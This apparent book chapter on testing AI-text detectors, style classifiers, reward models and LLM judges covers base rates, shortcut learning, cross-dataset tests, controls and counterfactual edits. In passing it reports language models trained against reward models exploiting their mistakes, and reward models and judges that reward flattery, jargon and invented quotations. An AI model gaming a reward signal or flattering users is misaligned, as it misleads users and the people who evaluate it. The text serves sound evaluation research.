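A developer's choice of base model can matter as much as the data used to train the evaluator. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human preferences, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of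 "Freedom". Since the preference data was identical, it can't explain the difference.

### What a score of 98% means

A detector may report that an essay is "98% AI-generated". As Schnell points out, this could be the probability that an AI wrote the essay, the share of its sentences that seem AI-written, its rank in some reference collection, or an internal score rescaled to look like a percentage. When a style classifier gives an LLM's imitation of Proust a score of 0.98, the score can't be the probability that Proust wrote the text, since we already know that an LLM did.

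Reward scores are even less like probabilities. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, and the models gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of this variation may be harmless, because training usually fixes only the differences between scores. One model can score every answer to a question two points higher than another model does and still rank the same answer highest.

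A detector's score can be read as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that an AI wrote 98% of the texts that score 98%. But calibration depends on the share of texts that are AI-written. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a collection that is half AI-written. A score of 98% is then 49 times as likely for an AI text as for a human one. In a class where only 1% of essays are AI-written, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 1 to 99 before looking at its score. Multiplying by 49 gives odds of 49 to 99, or a probability of about 33%.

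The same problem affects detectors that give only a yes or no. Schnell considers one with a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of AI-written essays, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of human ones. Out of 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-written, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags are correct, or about 16%. If half the essays were AI-written, it would flag 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and 95% of its flags would be correct. In general, where p is the share of essays that are AI-written:

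share of flags that are correct = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The best current detectors make far fewer false accusations than this. At the rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, about 99% of its flags would be correct even if only 1% of essays were AI-written. If the true false-positive rate were five times as high, about 95% of its flags would be correct in that case. These figures assume that the essays resemble the test documents.

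Base rates also matter when someone uses a detector to estimate how much of a collection is AI-written. Schnell's hypothetical detector flags 5.9% of the essays when the true share is 1%. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate: (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01. When AI text is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the result a lot. Here, assuming 4% instead of 5% would double the estimate to about 2%.

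None of this arises when researchers already know that a machine wrote all the text, because there is no authorship left to infer.

### When a reliable classifier needs no explanation

One could argue that a classifier's rule doesn't matter as long as its answers are right. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The headline classifiers identified the newspaper more reliably than human readers did, so perhaps researchers should use them without worrying about how they do it.

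For some purposes, it doesn't matter which features a classifier uses. Suppose an archivist has 10,000 real headlines from the *Post* and the *Times* but has lost the record of which paper printed each one. The headlines come from the same years and sections as the classifier's test set. A classifier with 80% accuracy will label about 8,000 of them correctly, whether it uses irony or quotation marks. If quotation marks are a more reliable sign of the newspaper, a classifier that uses them is better for this task.

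The argument depends on the new cases being like the test cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. It was accurate on the test images, but the ink would be missing if a clinic used the classifier before a doctor had examined the lesion.

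A researcher evaluating a generator also has no correct answer to check the classifier's label against. The archivist could find a real headline's source in an old copy of the paper, but no record shows whether a generated headline is in the style of the *Post*. The researcher needs the label to indicate style, and the test accuracy measured only how well the classifier identified the newspaper a headline came from.

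A researcher could show that the classifier is reliable for this purpose without explaining how it works. If its scores had matched careful readers' ratings of style across ten different generators, that would be a good reason to trust it on an eleventh of the same kind, whatever cues it used. Accuracy on the original data can't replace this check, because without further assumptions it doesn't show which model will work on a different kind of data (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, *Predicting is not Understanding*, 2022).

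The check would also stop being valid if developers began training generators to score well on the classifier, because that training would reward text that the classifier mistakenly scores highly. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against reward models in this way, and the reward models' scores for the output diverged more as training went on. Averaging the scores of five reward models helped but didn't solve the problem, since all five could make the same mistake. In one case, all of them favorably scored a long-winded reply that didn't answer the user.

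Researchers can hardly check a classifier of newspaper style against readers' judgments, because readers do little better than guessing. A researcher who wants to claim that a generator has learned the style therefore has to find out which cues the classifier uses.

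## Checking whether the classifier relies on topic, source, length or formatting

Several checks for shortcuts don't require access to the classifier's internals. They need only labeled text and sometimes a second classifier trained on it. Some show that a cue, such as length, could explain the classifier's accuracy, and others test whether the classifier depends on that cue.

### Predicting the label from one feature

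The simplest check is to see how well a single surface feature predicts the label. The researcher counts the words in each text, finds the cutoff that best separates the two classes in the training data, and applies it to the test data. The researcher can do the same with the number of paragraphs or colons, or predict the label from the website each text came from. If one of these rules is nearly as accurate as the classifier, the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that it has learned anything beyond that feature.

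Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a preregistered study by a single researcher, ran several such baselines on 1,882 Russian documents. People had written 803 of them before 2022, and four LLMs had written the rest. Kirichenko trained each classifier on some groups of documents, tested it on others and measured AUROC, the chance that a random machine-written document scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the medians over 13 ways of dividing up the documents:

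| Information the classifier had | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| The document's source | 1.000 |
| 22 countable features of the text | 0.997 |
| Four layout features | 0.978 |
| Genre | 0.667 |
| Length | 0.436 |

The source separates the classes perfectly because no source supplied both. The human texts came from websites and archives, and the machine-written ones came straight from the LLMs. The classifier with 22 features wasn't given the source labels, so this perfect separation doesn't show that it relied on source. But because of the separation, nobody can tell from these documents whether a classifier has learned to recognise machine writing or the traces of a web page. The layout result is more worrying, because a detector can use layout, and four layout counts did almost as well as the 22 features.

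The source-only classifier also wasn't a usable detector, even when it ranked documents perfectly. When the human documents came from an unfamiliar website, it typically labeled all of them machine-written at the usual cutoff.

If a baseline that uses a single feature scores poorly, that rules out only that feature. Length was useless here, but the classifier could still have relied on something nobody thought to measure, or on several weak cues together. A baseline that scores well doesn't prove that the classifier uses the same cue either, as BERT's results on MultiNLI showed.

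### Matching the classes on topic and length

If the classes differ in topic or length, the researcher can remove the difference and test again. The researcher can keep only the texts that have a close counterpart in the other class, as with the topic-aligned Italian headlines, or create counterparts, for instance by asking an LLM for an essay on the same subject and of the same length as each human essay.

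A large fall in accuracy on the matched texts suggests that the classifier relied on the property that no longer differs. But accuracy can also fall because matching removed some of the style the classifier was meant to detect. If a columnist is ironic mainly about politics, for example, removing the politics columns removes most of the irony, so even a classifier that recognises irony will do worse.

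To find out why detectors flag chatbots' text more often than base models' text, Anand and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same openings and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. The detector GPTZero still flagged 84.5% of the chatbots' continuations and 2.9% of the base models', a gap nearly as large as Pangram's. Differences in assigned topic or length can't explain gaps of that size, but differences in layout and punctuation could, because the researchers didn't match those.

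Matching controls only for the features the researcher measured and any others that correlate with them. Two essays with the same subject and word count can still differ in formatting, for example if one is a single block of text and the other is a bulleted list.

### Topic and style in authorship classifiers

Topic is especially hard to separate from style when the classes are authors, because people choose what to write about. If one columnist usually writes about sailing and another about gardening, a classifier can tell them apart by words like "mast" and "compost", even in held-out columns.

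A better test uses the sailing writer's few columns about gardening and the gardening writer's few about sailing. A classifier that relies on topic will usually name the wrong author for these columns, so its accuracy will fall well below 50%, while one that relies on style will stay well above 50%. A result near 50% is ambiguous, because the two cues may be cancelling out or the classifier may have no useful cue. If both columnists always write about their usual subjects, the columns alone can't show whether the classifier relies on topic or style.

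Researchers evaluating a generator can also rewrite its output in a neutral style and score that version. The classifier of scientific abstracts still assigned 31.0% of the neutral versions to their original authors, so it would have to assign imitations to the imitated author more often than that for the result to count as evidence of style.

The French imitations of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar avoid part of this problem because they all tell the same story. But an LLM asked to imitate Proust might add a duchess to the story, and that could raise the classifier's Proust score just as a long sentence could.

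One way to check for reliance on topic is to replace names and other uncommon words with a placeholder, leaving the punctuation and words such as "of" and "which". If the classifier still assigns the imitations to the intended authors, it can do so without the removed words. A failure is harder to interpret, because an author's choice of uncommon words is partly a matter of style.

### Testing on another collection

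Matched texts usually come from the same collection as the training data, so a stricter test uses texts that someone else collected in a different way. If accuracy falls sharply on these texts, the classifier has probably learned something specific to the collection it was trained on.

Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, found a large drop of this kind. A detector based on RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on scientific abstracts from the collection it was trained on, but 0.33 on scientific abstracts from another collection. A classifier that puts every text in the same class also gets 0.33 when the two classes are equally common. A change of genre can't explain the drop, since both sets of texts were scientific abstracts.

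Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, ran the test in both directions using two benchmarks. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction. COLING is larger and more varied, with text from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and student essays. They measured 38 properties of each text, such as its number of paragraphs and the variety of its vocabulary, and kept the 30 most useful for each benchmark. They then trained four standard types of classifier on each benchmark.

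The table gives their F1 scores for the AI-written class. The last row, which isn't from the paper, shows the F1 score a detector would get by labeling every text as AI, given the share of AI text in each test set.

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
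| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Labeling everything AI | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |

The classifiers trained on PAN CLEF did very well on it but badly on COLING. The score for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, fell from 96.9 to 67.2. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned features of the dataset instead of signs of machine authorship.

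They are more positive about the other direction, because the classifiers trained on COLING scored about as well on PAN CLEF as on COLING itself. But the last row suggests that the scores had little room to fall, since most are close to what a detector would get by flagging everything. The random forest, the best of the four on COLING, wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts there, or 74%. COLING is clearly a hard benchmark for these features, and when a classifier does poorly on the dataset it was trained on, we can't learn much from an equally poor score on another.

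The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, to see which features mattered most. The top feature for the PAN CLEF classifier was the variety of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For COLING it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how much the text shrinks when compressed. On COLING, the AI texts that the random forest correctly flagged had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it cleared had a median of 17. A student could plausibly be accused of using AI because they pasted an essay into a box that removes line breaks.

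A calculation error may explain some of the collapse from PAN CLEF to COLING. The paper measures the variety of parts of speech as an entropy, which reflects how evenly a text uses the different tags. The average is about 2.3 for PAN CLEF's human texts and 12.0 for COLING's. An entropy of 12 would require more than 4,000 different tags, but English taggers use about 50 at most. The researchers therefore probably calculated this feature, the most important one in the PAN CLEF classifier, differently on the two benchmarks. Plotting each feature's range in both collections before testing would catch this kind of problem.

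They also tested the best classifier from each benchmark on LLMs released after both datasets. The table shows the share of AI texts that each classifier missed.

| Generator | Trained on PAN CLEF | Trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Neither classifier was reliable on all three models, and each had trouble with a different one. A test on only one of these models could therefore have made either classifier look excellent. The test set also contained no human text, so a low miss rate does not show that a classifier can tell AI text from human text. The COLING classifier caught 96.5% of DeepSeek's texts, but a detector that flags 74% of human texts should catch most AI texts too.

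However, these features can carry over to new text, even if a single classifier trained on them often doesn't. When the researchers combined the four PAN CLEF classifiers and tested them on a third benchmark, Ghostbuster, the combination's average F1 was 94.6, compared with 64.0 for the support vector machine alone.

Passing a cross-collection test is good evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on a quirk of one dataset, but weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on a shortcut many datasets share. If two teams copy human text from web pages and get machine text directly from an LLM, the human text in both collections may contain the same traces of web pages, and a classifier that relies on those traces will pass.

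### Testing on other groups of writers

A detector can also fail on text by people who write differently from those in its training data. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but only 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

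The two sets of essays also differed in the writers' age, the task and the source, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the language was responsible. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

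These edits kept each essay's subject and source, so they support the researchers' explanation. Many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, which tends to be low for writers with a small vocabulary because their words are easier to predict. ChatGPT had revised both sets, so its involvement can't explain why one score rose and the other fell. The detectors also rated the TOEFL essays as less likely to be AI-written after ChatGPT had rewritten them, which is the opposite of what a teacher would need.

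The 61% figure is out of date, and it never applied to all detectors. ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test, built detectors that were close to 100% accurate on GRE essays. Detectors that accurate are unlikely to have had a bias as large as the one in 2023, unless non-native speakers wrote very few of the essays. Desai and colleagues found that the best current detectors also make very few errors on human text overall.

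A low overall rate can still hide a problem in a small group, and weaker detectors remain in use. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four open detectors on American students' essays from the same assessments, a fairer comparison than the one in 2023. Desklib correctly classified 77% of essays by English learners as human, compared with 85% of other students' essays. The other three also did two to six percentage points worse on learners' essays.

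The type of text mattered much more than the type of student. Desklib recognised only 35% of short texts in standard American English. Comparing short messages from one group with essays from another would therefore show a very large apparent bias, mostly due to length and genre.

Other recent evidence is mixed. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a 2026 review of research on medical students, gives a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native speakers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. These rates are a poor guide to the best current detectors, which perform very differently. But Kirichenko also cites a 2026 comparison of 16 systems, by Stowe and colleagues, in which English learners' essays were still more likely to be labelled machine-written. A school that wants to use a detector should therefore measure the detector's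 false-positive rate on essays that students like its own wrote before LLMs were available.

### Features that work across many collections

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, August 2026) is the best evidence that detectors can learn more than accidents of their datasets, despite their failures to transfer. The study compared about 5,000 human texts with about 40,000 texts by eight LLMs across five domains: Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and short stories.

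The researchers described each text with 14 numbers, such as its average sentence length and percentage of punctuation. Logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, separated human from AI text with 91.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers for a single domain were 92.6% to 95.8% accurate. Classifiers for a single LLM were 92.5% to 99.1% accurate for seven of the eight models, and 79.5% accurate for GPT-OSS 120B.

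Two of the 14 features were among the five most important in almost every classifier. Lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was in the top five for 13 of the 14 classifiers. Word entropy, which is high when a text spreads its usage evenly over many words, was in the top five for 12. AI text was higher on both.

A classifier that uses lexical diversity may be relying on length, because writers repeat more words as a text goes on. When Shan and colleagues removed the two features that directly measure length, accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. They also divided the texts into four groups by length and trained a classifier on each. Accuracy was between 90.2% and 95.3%, and lexical diversity was the most important feature in all four groups.

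These checks make length an unlikely explanation for the overall result, but they don't show that a detector trained on one domain would work on another. The researchers left out one LLM or domain at a time to see whether the same features stayed important in the remaining data. They didn't report accuracy on the omitted LLM or domain. The detectors trained this way also shared most of their training data, which would make their important features look similar anyway.

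Pudasaini and colleagues calculated lexical diversity in essentially the same way, but their averages are less consistent. AI text was more diverse than human text on PAN CLEF (0.590 to 0.555), less diverse on COLING (0.608 to 0.626) and equally diverse on Ghostbuster. The AI texts were shorter on average in all three datasets, which should have made them look more diverse. Kirichenko reports that Fredrick and Craven found in 2025 that the direction of the difference depends on which human writers researchers compare with the machine.

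It isn't clear how strong the footprint is in more recent models. In a smaller test, the same method was 82.1% accurate for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. That could mean these models write more like people. But accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was also lower in another small test (80.7%) than in the main one (97.8%), so the size or design of the smaller tests may partly explain the lower accuracy.

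The footprint also changed when LLMs edited human text instead of writing their own. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. The 14 features separated generated text from human text with an AUROC of 0.97, but edited text from human text with only 0.80. A neural detector designed for edited text separated edited from human text with an AUROC of 0.97, so editing leaves differences that the 14 features don't capture.

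The study provides a demanding baseline for judging an evaluator. A neural detector with 92% accuracy on similar data may have learned nothing beyond what 14 simple numbers capture. Those numbers may reflect a real habit of LLMs, but finding that a text uses many different words is much narrower than finding that it doesn't sound human.

### Removing punctuation and layout

Punctuation and layout are easier to remove than topic. The researcher can convert all quotation marks to the same form, replace long dashes with hyphens, delete bold type and headings, and join the paragraphs. Both classes need the same treatment, because cleaning only one would create a new difference between them.

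The first step is to run the existing classifier on the cleaned test texts. If it is as accurate as before, it doesn't need the removed marks. If it is much less accurate, it may have relied on them, or the cleaned texts may be too different from its training data. The next step is to train a new classifier on cleaned text. Its accuracy shows how well the words alone can separate the classes, though the new classifier may use different cues from the old one.

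The new classifier can also replace the old one as the evaluator. It can't give a generator a higher score for copying curly quotation marks if those marks aren't in its input. For the Italian headlines, using it would show whether the generators' success depended on such marks. However, its scores would also not reflect punctuation that really is part of a newspaper's style.

Published results support running this test. SHAP ranked punctuation marks and whitespace among the most important features for the RoBERTa detector that Doughman and colleagues tested. Kirichenko's four layout features performed nearly as well as the full set of 22.

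When Kirichenko edited 60 documents, the classifier with all 22 features was fairly stable. Replacing the long dashes changed none of its classifications. Removing headings changed 0.3% of them and altering the markup changed 2.3%, although about half the documents or more had no such formatting. Even a strong cue in the data may have little effect on most classifications if the classifier can also use other cues.

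Kirichenko removed the symbols that mark bold type from one article written by an LLM. The classifiers' estimates of the probability that a machine wrote it fell from at least 97% to between 3% and 23%, even though the text left after the software stripped out all formatting was identical, at 14,485 characters. The software had been treating the bold lines as headings. Without the symbols, it counted them as ordinary prose, which changed the measurements of the prose and reduced the count of bold passages from 76 to zero. A researcher who publishes a classifier therefore also needs to publish the program that prepares its input.

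Layout can even reverse the conclusion of an evaluation. Kirichenko asked each LLM to write articles from a neutral brief, and again from a brief telling it to avoid typical features of machine text. Four procedures scored how machine-like the articles were:

- an index with weights fixed in advance
- a trained classifier
- a measure of how predictable the words were to a language model
- an LLM judge

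The first three scored the second set of articles as less machine-like, so the special brief appeared to work, but the judge scored them as more machine-like. All four differences were small but statistically significant.

The three-to-one split isn't a simple vote, because the index and the classifier used the same features, and the classifier's comparison covered only one of the three genres. When Kirichenko left out the layout features, the index went from 1.8 points less machine-like to 2.0 points more, on a scale of 100, and the classifier's difference was no longer significant. The judge's evidence is also weak, because its average change was half a point out of 100, while its three scores for the same article typically spanned nearly five points.

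The word-predictability measure didn't depend on layout, and it still favored the special brief. Kirichenko concludes that the four procedures don't all measure a single quality that could be called "machine-like". A researcher who had run only the index could have reported that the brief succeeded or backfired, depending on whether headings and bold type counted.

### Running a negative control

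A negative control is a test in which the classifier should do no better than chance. The simplest one is to shuffle the "human" and "machine" labels, so that they no longer show who wrote each text, and then train and test the classifier as usual. If it still does better than chance, the procedure is flawed. For example, copies of the same text may be in both the training set and the test set.

Shuffling the labels can't detect an ordinary shortcut. Suppose every machine-written text has a colon. Shuffling breaks the connection between colons and labels, so the classifier will drop to chance even if it relied entirely on colons before.

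The shuffled-label control can also fail when there are too few sources. Kirichenko shuffled labels between whole sources to keep related documents together. The median AUROC was 0.361 instead of the expected 0.5, and individual results ranged from 0.001 to 0.998. With only four machine sources, the result depended on which sources got which label. An evaluator who ran the shuffle once could have got the expected 0.5 by chance. Kirichenko decided that the control wasn't feasible with the available documents.

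A more informative control tests the suspected shortcut on text that lacks the property. To check whether an AI-text detector responds to traces of web pages, a researcher can give it two sets of human-written text, such as old web articles and authors' manuscripts of similar articles. Since people wrote both sets, the detector should flag them at the same low rate. If it flags the manuscripts much more often, it is probably responding to their format.

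The same idea could be used to check for a shortcut copied by the other generators in the Italian headline study, which the mixed-newspaper generator couldn't rule out. Newspapers sometimes reprint a news agency's headline word for word. Neither paper's editors wrote these headlines, so the classifier shouldn't be able to identify which paper printed one. If it can, it is probably relying on something the website added, such as its own form of quotation mark. If it can't, it probably isn't relying on the website's typography, but it could still be relying on something as minor as the colons that editors put in the headlines they write themselves.

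## Editing one feature at a time to see whether the score moves

A feature can predict an evaluator's scores without affecting them. Suppose a reward model gives negative film reviews lower scores than positive ones, but the negative reviews in the collection also contain more typos. The model may be penalizing the typos rather than the sentiment. Scoring more reviews from the same collection won't show which, because the extra negative reviews will have more typos too. Matching the reviews on typos would remove that difference but not any others between the two groups.

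A counterfactual edit avoids this by changing one feature of a text and keeping the rest as close to the original as possible. The two versions form a minimal pair, and any difference between their scores comes from the edit. Desai and colleagues changed the years in dated documents in this way and found that an LLM's verdicts hardly changed.

Some edits are easy to make exactly, such as replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones or adding a fixed sentence. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested LLM judges by adding short statements to answers, some suggesting prestige or popular approval, without changing any character of the original answers.

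Tone, jargon and vagueness are harder to edit on their own because no search-and-replace rule can add or remove them, so researchers usually ask an LLM to rewrite the text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes such rewrites as approximations, since nobody can produce a perfect counterfactual. The main problem is that the LLM often changes other features too.

### Rewriting twice

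Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to correct for these unwanted changes. They noticed that GPT-4o fixed typos in nearly every text it rewrote, whatever they had asked it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of fixing typos along with the effect of the feature. Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites with each other:

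1. Label each text by whether it has the feature, such as positive sentiment.
2. Ask an LLM to reverse the feature and change nothing else.
3. Ask the LLM to reverse the feature again in the new version.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all the texts.

In symbols, R(y) is the score of text y, Re(y, 1) is a rewrite that has the feature and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that lacks it. The difference for each text is:

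- if the original has the feature: δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if the original lacks it: δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The estimated effect is the average δ. Researchers can also average δ separately for the two groups, and the results may differ. Someone who suspects that a particular cue raised a generator's score should look at the generated texts that already contain the cue.

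Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The table shows what happened to one of them:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr…" | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite: "Great to see some of my favorite stars…" | No | −5.6 |
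| Second rewrite: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars…" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. As the researchers added typos to more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

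Another test of the method used an ordinary sentiment classifier, whose scores shouldn't depend on length. The reviews were selected so that a growing share of the positive ones were long, until all of them were. The simple difference in average score between long and short reviews changed greatly with the selection, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is affordable for most evaluations.

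RATE assumes that the LLM makes the same unwanted changes whichever way it is changing the feature, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own effect. The method also compares a text the LLM has rewritten once with one it has rewritten twice. The effect of fixing typos cancels out if the LLM fixes them all the first time, but if each rewrite makes the prose a little blander, that effect won't cancel out.

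When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than simple averages had suggested. They concluded that the models' well-known preference for long answers might be mostly an artifact of how people had measured it. But in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found problems with length in five high-quality reward models. These findings may not conflict, because the effect of length depends on what the extra words say. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers longer and "change *nothing* else", which is strictly impossible because a rewriter has to add something, whether a useful example or a repeat of the last sentence.

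### When responding to a feature is a fault

A change in score shows that the evaluator responds to the edit, but not that it shouldn't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared evaluators' responses with people's. They studied five features of LLM answers:

- length
- structure, such as list formatting
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
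- vagueness, meaning many general claims instead of a few specific ones

They used RATE to make 100 pairs of answers for each feature. In one example, the plain answer says exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the version with jargon says it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then tested four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same pairs.

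They calculated two numbers for each feature:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model favors the answer with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Their skew, or how often they favored the answer with more of a feature, was by itself a poor guide to where they disagreed with people. The models favored the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. The models favored the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which looks like no preference. But people chose that answer only 20.9% of the time, and the models disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs. A rule that always chose the plainer answer would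 have disagreed with people on only 20.9%.

Miscalibration was also over 50% for vagueness. The LLM judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The human majorities are an uncertain standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement on each pair as 1 if all three people agreed and two-thirds if only two did, so three people choosing between two answers at random would average 75%. The actual averages were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. People could also declare a tie, which lowers the average expected by chance, but these majorities were clearly weak, and even an excellent evaluator would often have disagreed with them. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but because those questions required expertise, the judges were three of the study's authors, who knew what it was testing.

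The training data may explain why the reward models came to accept jargon. All four were trained on the same collection of human preferences. In a sample of it, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have liked the expertise that often comes with technical terms, but disliked the terms when an edit added them without any expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. In either case, a model trained on the original pairs could learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

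The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with more training. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected. Training on these pairs teaches a model that adding a feature such as jargon doesn't make a worse answer better. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

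Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 percentage points. It also fell by 3.4 points for length but rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, though these three changes were small enough to be chance. Still, it isn't surprising that penalizing lists didn't bring the models closer to people who like them. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that training five reward models on edited pairs raised accuracy on one difficult benchmark by only 2.0 percentage points on average. Editing the models' internal weights directly worked better.

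Whether sensitivity to a feature is a fault therefore depends on the construct, the property the score is meant to measure. If the construct is what readers prefer, a reward model that favors lists as much as readers do is working correctly. The same preference would be a fault in an evaluator of Proust's style, or in an evaluator of factual accuracy, because putting a false claim in a list doesn't make it true. When the construct is something other than preference, agreement with people isn't enough. About half of the human majorities favored the more flattering answer, but an evaluator of honesty shouldn't reward flattery just because they did.

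Edits can also test whether a feature can outweigh the quality of the text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this by removing the feature from the better of two answers and adding it to the worse one. A judge that slightly favors confident wording may still choose the better answer. If the judge switches to the worse answer, its preference is large enough to change an evaluation's result.

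### Finding features that nobody thought to test

Bharadwaj and colleagues could test only the five features they had chosen. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had LLMs look for new ones in Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a major ranking of reward models. They began by collecting answers to questions on 20 topics, along with the reward model's scores. The search then worked as follows:

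1. An LLM compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same question and proposes features that might explain the difference.
2. Another LLM adds each feature to existing answers with as few changes as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
4. The program keeps features that the reward model favors and Claude doesn't, asks an LLM for variations on them, and tests those too.

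The researchers checked the most promising features with three different rewriting LLMs, so that one LLM's habits were less likely to explain the result. They then tested the resulting 17 candidates on new questions. For ten of these features, both the reward model's preference for the feature and Claude's preference against it were statistically significant.

The strangest preference was for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident. One sampled answer contained a typo, so an LLM suggested typos as a feature, then doubled words, then extra spacing. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with typos or doubled words but higher scores to answers with extra spaces. None of the ordinary answers the researchers checked had triple spaces, so correlations in those answers could not have revealed it.

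When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model also favored answers containing an invented quotation from a named official. This finding is more worrying for anyone who uses reward scores to measure quality. The researchers then added other specific, false details to answers. The average score rose by 2.5 points, but Claude preferred the edited answer only 15.6% of the time.

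It is debatable whether some of the ten are faults, such as suggesting that a person upset about a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional, or adding a checklist when a user asks for help reporting misconduct. The researchers reviewed the candidates by hand and judged them undesirable, but others might find these additions sensible. The search finds disagreements between a reward model and Claude, and someone still has to decide which is right.

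In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead trained an LLM to write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, that would let an LLM judge reproduce a reward model's choices. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users, one rubric put a high value on concrete content "even if minor inaccuracies" and included a preference for accepting the user's premise. Rubrics for this reward model reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs of answers.

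A rubric of this kind is easy to read, but it could predict the reward model's choices by listing features that only correlate with the ones the model uses. Its criteria are best treated as suggestions for what to edit.

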